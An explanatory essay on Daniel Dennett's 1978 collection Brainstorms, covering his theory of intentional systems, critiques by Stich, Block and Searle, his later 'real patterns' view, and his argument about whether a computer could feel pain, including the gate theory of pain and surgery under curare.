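# Dennett's Brainstorms (1978) on intentional systems and whether computers can feel pain

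## What is Brainstorms, and what theory of mind does it defend?

*Brainstorms* (1978) is a collection of seventeen essays by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) on belief, consciousness, free will and whether machines can have minds. Ten had appeared in print before. In a preface dated February 1978, Dennett presents all seventeen as parts of a single theory of mind, which revises the one in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

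The essays fall into four parts. Part I is about when we may ascribe beliefs and other mental states to something, and it opens with "Intentional Systems" (1971). Part II covers psychology as a science, including behaviourism and artificial intelligence. Part III covers dreams, mental images and experience, and ends with "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain". Part IV covers free will and what makes something a person. Its last chapter, "Where Am I?", is a science-fiction story in which surgeons separate the narrator's brain from his body. All but one of the essays began as talks, so they are fairly easy to read and repeat one another in places. The exception, a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, first appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1977, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch.

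The publisher, Bradford Books, was a new press that Harry and Betty Stanton ran from their house in the Vermont ski country. In his *Autobiography* for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Dennett recalls giving up the royalties on the first 3,000 copies. In return, the Stantons published a paperback at the same time as the hardback and let him veto its price. The heading of John Haugeland's review, *Daniel C. Dennett, Brainstorms* (1980), lists the paperback at $8.95 and the hardback at $18.95. MIT Press later bought the imprint, kept the Stantons on as its editors and issued its own paperback in 1981. Penguin Random House's *Brainstorms* page describes a fortieth anniversary edition with a new introduction by Dennett.

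Dennett had in mind a few narrow AI systems. Chess programs played well. The Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey could plan a route through a few rooms and push blocks, and Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU followed typed English instructions about toy blocks in a simulated scene.

### What two believers have in common

A belief is about something, such as snow or the weather. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which is different from doing something on purpose. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have intentionality. Many later philosophers concluded that the mental is not reducible to the physical. Dennett uses a linguistic test. An idiom such as "believes that" is intentional if replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. For example, someone may believe that the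 morning star is bright without believing that Venus is, although they are the same planet. An idiom is also intentional if its objects need not exist, as when a child wants a unicorn.

Dennett builds his introduction around a puzzle about such states. Two creatures both believe that snow is white. What do they have in common?

According to type identity theory, their brains are in the same physical state. The name comes from the distinction between a token, which is a single event such as one twinge of pain, and a type, which is a kind of event such as pain in general. Identity theorists matched types with types. For every mental predicate M they expected to find a predicate P, in the vocabulary of the physical sciences, such that

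(x)(Mx ≡ Px)

In words, anything is M if and only if it is P. For example, something would be in pain exactly when it had a brain in a certain physical condition. Dennett accepts that every mental event is a physical event in the brain, but thinks it "utterly unlikely" that each type of mental event matches a type of physical event. He illustrates this with clocks and can-openers. Every clock is a purely physical thing, but a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all register ten in the morning, and it is hard to believe that physics or chemistry could supply a predicate true of all clocks and of nothing else. Clocks have their purpose in common, and so do can-openers.

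Turing-machine functionalism avoids this difficulty. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. A Turing machine is an abstract computer governed by a table of rules. For each state of the machine and each symbol it reads, the table specifies what the machine writes and which state it enters next. The same table can run on very different hardware. On this view, two systems that believe snow is white need not be physically alike. They are like two computers that run the same program and have reached the same point in it.

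Dennett finds this too strong as well. People differ in their nature and nurture, and he sees no more reason to expect any two of them to run the same program than to expect their brains to have the same chemical description. His objection is strongest if a mental state is a state of the whole machine, since two people would then have to match in everything to share one belief. Dennett also applies it to looser senses of "same program," where the fact that people differ supports it less. A functionalist could reply that two programs may differ nearly everywhere and still have one small part in common.

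A later chapter contains a more pointed example, which the philosopher Stephen Stich retells in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted in his 2011 collection). Engineers build two robots to match a woman called Mary. One of them, Ruth, has inner processes that model Mary's as closely as you like. The other, Sally, gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them differently, and its delays and errors may not match Mary's. If we ascribe all of Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally, we predict Sally's actions just as well as we predict Ruth's. A functionalist can still insist that Sally only behaves as though it had Mary's beliefs. Dennett's account does not distinguish between having beliefs and behaving as though one had them, because its test for having beliefs is whether ascribing them successfully predicts behavior.

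Dennett's own answer to the puzzle is that x believes that snow is white if and only if we can predictively attribute to x the belief that snow is white. He admits that this looks circular, like defining a horse as any animal to which the word "horse" applies, but defends it by comparison with Turing machines. Two devices in the same logical state may have nothing in common except that one system of description fits both and lets us predict what both will do. Talk of Turing machines doesn't need to be translated into something more basic. It is legitimate because it has rules for its application and lets us make predictions. Talk of beliefs would be legitimate on the same terms, and the concept of an intentional system supplies the rules. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it is rational. Dennett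 suggests calling the theory "type intentionalism" if it must have a name.

In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett had already distinguished two levels at which we talk about people. At the personal level we describe what a whole person believes or feels, and at the sub-personal level we describe the machinery inside the person. Identity theorists and Turing-machine functionalists looked in the machinery for what people who share a belief have in common, while Dennett looks for it in the whole person. Stich counts this among the main virtues of the theory. If believing that snow is white were a particular brain state or program state, and scientists then found that people share no such state, it would seem to follow that there is no such belief. Dennett has a moral reason to avoid that conclusion, because he holds that if people never truly believe or want anything, they never truly act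 responsibly either.

### Church's thesis and the "intentional coin"

Dennett does not claim that he can prove his theory. He compares it to Church's thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church proposed in the 1930s. The thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure, an informal term for a clear recipe of simple steps. Nobody can prove this, because "effective procedure" has no formal definition, but mathematicians generally accept it and gain a precise concept in place of a vague one.

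Dennett claims that we can characterise every mental phenomenon in terms of intentional systems. He starts from the first half of Brentano's thesis, that everything mental is intentional, and so turns a traditional argument against reduction into a reduction of sorts. In "Intentional Systems" he asks whether there are "mental treasures that cannot be purchased with intentional coin". He answers no and argues for this case by case. Chapter 5 covers invention and chapter 8 covers dreams, followed by two chapters on mental images and related phenomena and then the one on pain. Four later chapters cover free will. Pain looks like one of the hardest cases, since a pain does not seem to be about anything.

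Dennett recalls that Church was in the audience when he presented "Intentional Systems" at Princeton in December 1970. The comparison with Church's thesis is generous to Dennett. Mathematicians trust that thesis partly because several independent definitions of computability turned out to cover the same functions, and nothing similar has happened with the concept of an intentional system. Dennett concedes that his concept is "woefully informal and unsystematic compared with Turing's", which he attributes in part to the messiness of everyday talk about minds.

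### The people who have fatigues

Type intentionalism, as stated so far, assumes that everyday mental words such as "belief" and "pain" pick out real kinds of thing, and then explains what the members of each kind share. Dennett thinks this assumption is false, and he invents a society to show how everyday mental words could fail to pick out real kinds.

Dennett imagines a society whose members speak English, except that when they are tired they talk of having "fatigues". They have fatigues in the eyes and of the spirit, and their athletes hold that five in the legs are worth ten in the arms. They know nothing of our physiology. When visitors describe it to them, they ask what fatigues are, where they are, what they consist of, and whether the same fatigue can go away and come back. The visitors might say that fatigues don't exist, and some of the locals would reply that anyone who doubts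 them should run around the block a few times.

Dennett is unmoved by the retort, which misses the point because nobody has denied that runners get tired. The visitors can agree to call many sentences about fatigues true, and can describe the bodily conditions that make them true, while refusing to identify a fatigue with anything. That brings them close to eliminative materialism, the view that some everyday mental terms pick out nothing real and that better ones will replace them. Dennett says the same of beliefs, desires, pains, mental images and experiences "as all these are ordinarily understood", without denying that people suffer.

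Dennett's claims about pain and belief go further than his fatigues example. In that story only the noun fails, and "tired" is still a fair description of a body. But Dennett claims that even the attribute of being in pain is not "well-behaved", and that believing a particular thing is not a definable theoretical state. The example does not support these stronger claims, which depend on the case studies, including the chapter in which he argues that our concept of pain is incoherent.

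Stich found it exasperating that Dennett sets out to legitimise everyday mental notions and then, scarcely a page later, declares himself an eliminative materialist about the same ones. The introduction sorts these notions. Some everyday mental terms, though not "belief" or "pain", may name features that a mature psychology will keep, and new terms will replace others. Dennett is a type intentionalist about the features named by the kept and new terms, and an eliminative materialist about the rest. Stich offers a consistent reading in which Dennett is systematising an improved successor to the everyday notion of belief, which keeps whatever was worth caring about in the old one.

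On that reading, the theory is less like Church's thesis, where the formal concept seems to cover the same things as the informal one. Dennett's concepts deliberately omit some of what the ordinary concepts cover, so someone has to decide what to keep. Stich points out that usefulness to science cannot be the only standard, because Dennett also wants to save the beliefs and desires that responsible action requires, and a successor concept that suited psychologists perfectly might not do that.

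### Reception

Reviewers liked the book. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, ranked it among the most important works on the nature of thought in the *New York Review of Books* of 29 May 1980. He already knew Dennett by then. In *Reminiscences of Dan Dennett* (2024), Hofstadter says that the story "Where Am I?" provoked him to write to Dennett proposing a joint anthology, which became *The Mind's I* (1981). Gilbert Harman greatly admired *Brainstorms* in his review for *The Philosophical Review*. Haugeland thought it important and a pleasure to read, but faulted its arguments about morality. Robert Cummins, in *Philosophical Topics*, judged it important and unusually entertaining.

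Stich expected Dennett's theories to shape the philosophy of mind for decades and thought much of their content was close to true. One of his two large complaints was about Dennett's instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are useful devices for prediction whether or not anything inside the believer corresponds to them. The other was about Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality".

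The book also reached people who worked with computers. A columnist in the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! (1982) liked that Dennett works from a system's behaviour and does not try to tackle thought "on a microscopic scale". John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spent the academic year 1979–80 in a research group with Dennett in Palo Alto and left page-by-page notes, *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981). He thought Dennett was often too optimistic about what AI had achieved. He wrote that "good chess" was fair but "superb checkers" might be too strong. He called the claim that programs could hold sophisticated conversations "definitely exaggerated", given what Dennett says elsewhere in the book about the limits of SHRDLU. He did not think this hurt the philosophy, which hardly depended on the details of AI research.

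McCarthy was harder on chapter 13, where Dennett argues that Gödel's theorem does not show that people can do things no machine can. He agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument. Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. McCarthy objected that Dennett had associated such sentences with Turing machines, when they belong to theories. Some Turing machines list the theorems of a theory, but a universal one, which can run any program, implements no particular theory.

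## When can a machine be treated as having beliefs and desires?

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways that someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He calls them stances.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's moves from the actual state of its circuits and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance for simple breakdowns. For example, anyone can predict that a computer will print nothing if it isn't plugged in.

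A player who takes the design stance ignores the circuits and follows the program's instructions by hand to find the move the machine was designed to make. This prediction assumes that every part works, so it fails if a part breaks.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way, which leaves the intentional stance. The player works out the best move, given the rules, the goals of chess and the information the computer has, and predicts that the computer will make it. This assumes that the machine is working properly and is well designed. A working machine with a badly designed program may make a poor move that nobody could predict by thinking about good chess. The method also fails to identify the computer's move if the player is too weak to find the best one, or if there is no single best one. In the second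 case, it can still narrow the options. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

To use the intentional stance, the player ascribes information and goals to the computer. Dennett considers it a small step to call these beliefs and desires. The computer has to use its information in choosing a move, not merely store it. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has the information in one sense, but he can't act on it.

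On this definition, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of someone trying to predict it. The same computer is an intentional system to its opponent, a designed object to the engineer who improves it, and a physical object to the person who repairs it, and none of them is mistaken. Dennett's definition is only about prediction, so he sets aside whether the computer "really" has beliefs and is happy to call them "Intentional whatnots" instead. This makes the concept easy to apply, because nobody has to settle first whether the machine is conscious, but it also postpones that question, which most of his critics wanted answered.

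### The mouse, the cat and the cheese

People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat to its left and cheese to its right, we expect it to go right, even if we have never studied mice in mazes. We ascribe to it the beliefs that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and the desires to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. Then we work out what it should do if those beliefs are true.

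The last step depends on assuming that the mouse is rational. We suppose it believes that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. If it could believe both and fail to draw the conclusion, it might just as well walk up to the cat, and we could predict nothing by ascribing the beliefs. We can equally well ascribe to the mouse a rule that leads straight from "cat on the left" to "don't go left", since Dennett does not picture it reciting logic.

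No real creature is perfectly rational. If a creature reasoned well about some subjects and badly about others, we could give it a separate set of rules for each. But each exception makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we return to using the design stance.

It is also hard to identify a creature's beliefs without already knowing its desires. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by appealing to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that mostly notice what matters to them and mostly want what is good for them, so we can start by ascribing the beliefs and desires a creature ought to have. He thinks this would work even for creatures on a distant planet, once we knew what fed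 and threatened them. It also works for the chess computer, because its programmers designed it to pursue its goals sensibly, as natural selection did with the mouse.

### The loan of intelligence

Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who would mishear, be uncooperative or misspeak.

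We can safely predict that mathematicians will give the right answer to a multiplication problem, but this prediction does not explain how they multiply. It rests on what the right answer is, and on the assumption that mathematicians are designed well enough to find it and want to give it. The same prediction would hold for any Martians we could talk to, so its success cannot support one theory of the brain over another. Dennett calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes the intelligence that psychology is supposed to explain.

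Theories about the brain can have the same gap. If a scientist says that one part of the brain sends a signal to another, something has to read the signal. A reader that understands messages is in effect a little man in the head, and his intelligence needs explaining too. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the scientist repays by replacing the reader with mechanisms that do simpler jobs, until nothing in the theory needs to understand anything. He recommends taking out such loans, as long as the scientist repays them. For example, chess programmers began by asking how to get a computer to consider the right moves, and ended with instructions that a machine can follow without understanding chess.

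The behaviourist B. F. Skinner refused to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and tried to predict bodily movements directly from physical stimuli. Dennett replies that Skinner's experiments worked because the cage left the animal only one sensible thing to do. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the law governing the mouse's behaviour linked stimuli to movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

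A behaviourist could say that the mouse has learned to get the bar down, by whatever movements this takes. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. The experimenter then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. If he had learned to respond to actual length, the illusion would not fool him, but we expect him to choose the line he believes is longer.

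These thought experiments show how hard it is to predict even simple behaviour without mentioning what the subject believes, though a behaviourist might find other ways to describe them.

### Dismantling a chess opponent

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that if neurophysiology could explain all our movements, nobody would ever act for a reason, and so nobody would be responsible for anything. Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, replies that a physical explanation makes no assumption about rationality either way. A desk calculator's wiring may guarantee that it prints 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, but 108 is still the right answer. Likewise, a person's action can have a complete physical cause and also be the reasonable thing to do.

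Moral responsibility requires the intentional stance, but Dennett does not think that taking this stance brings moral obligations with it. Donald MacKay had suggested that once we deal with something person to person, it has claims on us and we may not freely take it apart. Dennett thinks this confuses predicting a thing by treating it as rational with taking the personal stance, which adds moral commitment. A hunter can stalk a tiger by asking what a clever animal would do, then shoot it without contradicting himself. Similarly, we do nothing monstrous if we dismember a computer that we play chess with, or "even the robot with whom one has long conversations". Treating something as rational may strongly tempt us to take the personal stance toward it, but does not logically commit us to doing so.

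Dennett is right that predicting what something will do from its goals doesn't create a duty towards it. Hunting a tiger is a poor example, though, because many people would object that tigers can suffer, however stupid they are. Dennett also says that moral commitment is a choice that nobody can prove right or wrong. That is easy to accept about a chess computer, but if it also applies to people, it would be hard to say what mistake someone makes by refusing that commitment to them.

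Dennett later applied the distinction to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, he credits Deep Blue, not its engineers, with the victory, but denies that it has full moral responsibility.

What more would a machine need in order to be a person? Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), discusses six conditions:

1. It is rational.
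2. We ascribe beliefs, desires or other mental states to it.
3. We take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can reciprocate, by having beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett takes to be self-consciousness. It can ask itself what it wants and why, and try to talk itself into wanting something else.

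The first three conditions depend on one another, and any intentional system meets them, including the chess computer. Each later condition requires the ones before it. For example, language requires reciprocity because, according to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise that intention. Dennett concludes that writing a program in Fortran is not communicating with the computer in Grice's sense, because the program will run whether or not the computer recognises what the programmer intends.

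Dennett considers all six conditions necessary for being a person in the moral sense, but he doesn't claim that they are enough. Each is an ideal that real people only approach, and he sees no way to set a threshold for personhood that isn't arbitrary.

### People who make mistakes

Stich's complaint about idealised rationality rests on ordinary cases. An astronaut does a calculation by hand, gets it wrong and sends the spacecraft into a spin. A man with an allergy knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of hives, and eats the bar anyway. A boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, and we assume that he is bad at sums. We easily explain these actions by beliefs and desires. But if an intentional system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and wants only what it ought to want, none of these people fits the definition. Stich adds that, on that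 definition, psychologists who study errors in reasoning would be studying something incoherent.

He also rejects the appeal to evolution, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, and false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer as a result.

Dennett could keep the ideal of full rationality and say that when people fall short of it, no coherent account of their beliefs is possible. Stich thinks this is untrue of someone who has miscalculated a bank balance. Alternatively, Dennett could start from the ideal and subtract particular weaknesses of memory and reasoning. Stich prefers this option but would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves. This would explain why a slip in arithmetic does not puzzle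 us, but we are baffled by a safety officer who sees a red warning light, remembers his orders to evacuate the building when it comes on, and says it never occurred to him to do so.

Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), where he returned to the lemonade stand. A customer pays for a twelve-cent glass with a quarter, and the boy gives him eleven cents back instead of thirteen. We expect the boy to be surprised if we point this out, because we assume he believed he had given the right change. But he can also recognise the coins and presumably knows what they are worth. Dennett argues that no list of exactly what the boy believed at that moment fits everything he would say and do. We seldom need such a list, so it is enough to say that he made a mistake.

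Dennett also says that he uses "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, not to mean perfectly logical. This deals with most of Stich's examples, but it weakens the theory of intentional systems, which was supposed to provide clear rules for ascribing beliefs. The rules now depend on the predictor's own sense of good thinking. This is close to Stich's view that we measure others against ourselves.

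### Stored answers and the Chinese room

The philosopher Ned Block objected that intelligent-seeming behaviour can have the wrong kind of cause. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as sensible as a person's, so the intentional stance works on it. But Block thinks the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking.

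Dennett replies that nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up its answers in a store of complete conversations. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, ways to fill a conversation of 100 words. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, the programmers would still have to store 10²⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Anything that converses well must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs less storage.

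Block can accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition. His objection succeeds against the claim that predictable behaviour is all there is to having beliefs, but it is much weaker against the claim that, in the actual world, behaviour is good evidence of them.

John Searle objects that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program arranges symbols without attaching any meaning to them. In his 1982 review of Hofstadter and Dennett's *The Mind's I* in *The New York Review of Books*, he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People pass in more symbols, which are questions in Chinese, though he doesn't know it. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand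 a word of Chinese.

Hofstadter and Dennett reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, not to the man. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Nobody could memorise so much, but Searle considers that irrelevant.

The Chinese room argument does not apply directly to intentional systems, since Dennett had already denied that believers share a program. But it leads to an objection that does apply, which is that outsiders can ascribe an understanding of Chinese to the room and predict its answers even though the man inside knows he doesn't understand Chinese.

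Dennett uses a thermostat to explain what a machine's beliefs are about. The belief we might attribute to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, is hardly about heat, because the same inner state would be about the water level if the device were connected to a water tank. Suppose engineers add a camera that detects people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the device would work. Once we can't imagine any other setting, Dennett says that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

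Searle would say that the camera only supplies more symbols without meaning. He holds that people understand things because of what their brains do, and that a computer's symbols mean something only because people interpret them. Dennett rejects this contrast in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), a collection that includes "True Believers". He describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin also fits the slot, the same inner state comes to be about the local coin, because the machine now has a different function. Dennett holds that our own thoughts get their meaning in a similar way, from the functions our brains acquired through natural selection. Searle's thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on the assumption that the man's own understanding is the real kind.

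### From useful fictions to real patterns

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett was willing to call beliefs "idealized fictions". This invites the objection that whether something has beliefs depends on who is observing it. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this with Martians so intelligent that they could predict us from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. This raises the question of whether, from the Martians' point of view, we would have no beliefs.

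"True Believers" argues that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predicts every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. The Martian would still miss something real if it didn't see that he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, through countless other movements.

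Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. Mrs Gardner's husband telephones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human, who hears the call, predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision at a crossroads.

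Dennett now claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". In 1971 he had set aside the question of whether such things really are believers. He excludes a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defines a real pattern more exactly. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his example, a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits.

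The test allows for a lot of noise. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong at random, then recording which ones they are takes, with the best code, about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 730 bits if a quarter of them are wrong, which leaves room for a short description of the bars. It takes 900 bits if half are wrong, so describing the bars no longer saves anything and the pattern is gone.

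Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew the rule could predict everything by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but one who realised that the cells form a chess computer could predict its next move by working out the best one, at the risk of an occasional error. Nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is completely known, so the chess pattern is not something we imagine because we don't know the details.

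A good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation is that observers can't make a pattern work just by choosing to use it. Dennett accepts that two patterns may fit one person about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set of beliefs is right.

Pointing to a predictable pattern in behavior does not answer critics who care about what produces the pattern. Block's machine would pass Dennett's test of predictability. So would the "people" in a case Stich discusses, who turn out to be puppets that Martians control by radio. Dennett had conceded that such a discovery would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. Stich replies that the puppets are just as predictable as before, so on Dennett's definition nothing should have changed. Dennett could say that the best prediction would now mention the Martians' plans, but if the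 Martians always made the puppets act like ordinary people, mentioning those plans might not improve the prediction.

It is also unclear how real Dennett thinks beliefs are. Millhouse (2021) makes this complaint and proposes a different test, under which a physical system has a given pattern to a high degree only if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use all the time although nobody could find one by taking an object apart. "Fiction" is too dismissive a word for such things. But someone who thinks that belief requires a particular kind of inner process can accept that the patterns are real and still deny that the chess computer believes anything.

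## Why did Dennett say you can't make a computer that feels pain?

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, Dennett (1978) turns from thinking to feeling. The philosopher Keith Gunderson had noticed that AI researchers succeeded with tasks that need intelligence but made little progress with feelings. He concluded that making a machine feel was a different sort of task, which might need new hardware as well as cleverer programs. Dennett thinks this explains only part of the difficulty. Earlier claims about what computers could never do had usually failed on the details, so he tries to design a machine that feels pain and imagines a sceptic who objects at each step.

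### The anvil program

Meteorologists can simulate a hurricane, without making any rain, by writing a program that takes in descriptions of the weather and prints descriptions of what the hurricane will do. They need a good theory of hurricanes first, and writing the program exposes any gaps in it.

Dennett imagines simulating pain in the same way. Someone types that an anvil has fallen two feet onto the left foot of S, a person who has had no anaesthetic. The computer prints that S is hopping on his right foot and screaming. The sceptic objects that this simulates only outward behaviour, so the programmers add what happens inside S: certain nerve fibres fire, his heart speeds up and he forms a memory of the pain. The sceptic says that they have included the causes and effects of pain but not the pain itself. The programmers then add that S has a pain in his left foot, which starts as a dull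 pressure, begins to throb and becomes agonising.

The sceptic can still point out that nothing painful is going on in the computer. That is true, but a computer simulating a hurricane has no low air pressure inside it either, because a simulation only has to describe its subject correctly. The sceptic must really want a machine that has pains.

Dennett therefore turns the program into a robot's control system. The programmers rewrite its output in the first person, so that "S trembles" becomes "I tremble", and connect each description to a labelled light. Where they can, they replace the lights with working parts, such as an off-centre flywheel that shakes the machine. The robot whimpers, reports where it hurts and tries to duck falling objects. But a blinking light still represents the dull throb, and the sceptic objects that labelling a light "dull throb" doesn't make it one.

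Dennett finds this unfair because the sceptic has already accepted titanium legs and a typewriter for a voice, and the light comes on at the right times and has the right effects. The sceptic could answer that titanium legs really walk, whereas nobody has shown that the light is real pain. Dennett concludes that the sceptic wanted all along real pain made artificially, like the real urea that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesised in 1828.

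### Real pain and real Château Latour

Some things made artificially are the real thing, as synthetic urea is, while others, such as artificial flowers, are only imitations. Dennett uses wine to show why real pain might be hard to make. Even if no chemist or connoisseur could tell a laboratory copy from Château Latour, the copy would not be real Château Latour, because that has to come from a particular place and particular people, whereas real vodka can come from anywhere.

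Our concept of pain is similarly parochial. We associate pain with soft bodies that can die, and with our sense of whom it is wrong to hurt. Dennett thinks we could not judge whether a robot was in pain without also asking what we owed it, and a computer designer has little control over the answer.

This is one reason you can't make a computer that feels pain, but Dennett calls it "a bit of a red herring". The sceptic thinks of pain as something that happens inside him, whatever his origins or moral status, and can't imagine the same thing happening inside a robot. Besides, if the robot were good enough, people might start to comfort it or stop caring where it came from.

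The sceptic could say that the material matters. Dennett assumes that even the sceptic would expect a manufactured copy of himself, with the same chemistry, to feel pain. To deny pain to a copy made of something else, the sceptic would have to say either that only organic compounds can perform such complex functions, or that the chemistry itself is essential to pain. Dennett dismisses both as "highly implausible vitalistic claims", as though either implied that living matter has special powers. That is unfair to people who think the brain's chemistry matters for ordinary physical reasons. Searle, for instance, holds that understanding depends on what brains do, without appealing to a life force.

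### A flow chart of pain

Dennett draws a flow chart of the human pain system to find out what the robot would need. Signals from an injury travel along two kinds of nerve fibre. A-fibres are involved in sharp, stabbing pains, and C-fibres mostly carry slow, aching ones. The fibres meet at a "gate", which the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall had proposed in 1965. Activity in the A-fibres tends to close the gate to signals from the C-fibres, which would explain why rubbing a bruise helps.

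Signals that get through the gate take two paths. An evolutionarily old path through the limbic system makes pain awful, and a newer path through the thalamus to the cortex lets us perceive where the pain is and what it is like. Dennett cites the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated patients' exposed cortex and produced many effects but almost no pain.

The rest of the chart is more speculative. Dennett adds a filter, because paying attention to a film can dull a pain. He also adds a stage of perceptual analysis, where the brain interprets the signals. Arrows then lead to boxes for belief, desire and reasoning, since someone in pain normally believes he is in pain, wants it to stop and finds it hard to think.

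Neuroscientists have since revised the gate theory. *Pain modulation in the spinal cord* describes the original version as over-simplistic and based on very little data, and says Wall recognised its simplifications in 1996. According to *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited*, Wall had no doubt that a gate existed but considered its role and detailed mechanism open questions. The theory still changed how scientists think about pain. *A 5000-year overview of the history of pain through ancient civilizations* credits Melzack and Wall with showing that the spinal cord can weaken pain signals before they reach the brain. Dennett expected that his chart might need major revision, but his argument does not depend on its details, because he uses it mainly to show that the usual ingredients of pain can occur separately.

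### Morphine, needles and curare

Morphine separates some of these ingredients. People who take it when they are already in pain commonly report that the pain is as intense as before but no longer bothers them, which is known as reactive dissociation. People who take it before the pain would have started say they feel no pain. Dennett suggests that morphine acts mainly on the old path, and that it can't quickly reverse the effect once signals from that path have prepared the brain to interpret what it receives as pain. People who have had a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections to the brain's frontal lobes, also report intense pain that they don't mind.

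What an injury means to someone also affects how much it hurts. Soldiers with serious wounds often showed no discomfort while waiting for treatment in the safety of a field hospital, but complained bitterly about a clumsy blood draw. Dennett concludes that people normally feel pain only after the brain has interpreted the incoming signals.

His most disturbing example is surgery under curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles but does not dull sensation. In the 1940s some doctors mistook it for a general anaesthetic and used it in major operations. The patients lay still, but complained afterwards that they had been awake and had felt every cut. Most of them were infants and small children, which may be why the doctors did not believe them. Other doctors accepted the complaints only after a colleague took curare in a careful test and confirmed them.

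Dennett then imagines mixing curare with a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. Patients would suffer but never complain. He asks how we know that ordinary general anaesthetics don't work like this. Anaesthetists already routinely gave paralysing drugs, and some of their other drugs caused amnesia. One anaesthetist told Dennett that they sometimes gave scopolamine, which can cause amnesia, "to get us off the hook" when they thought a patient might have been awake.

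Dennett answers that general anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a part of the brain that arouses the cortex. Signals from the scalpel still reach the cortex, but they die out before the brain can finish interpreting them. If pain depends on that interpretation, the patient feels no pain. This is reassuring only if the patient has had enough anaesthetic, and a paralysed patient who has had too little can't tell anyone.

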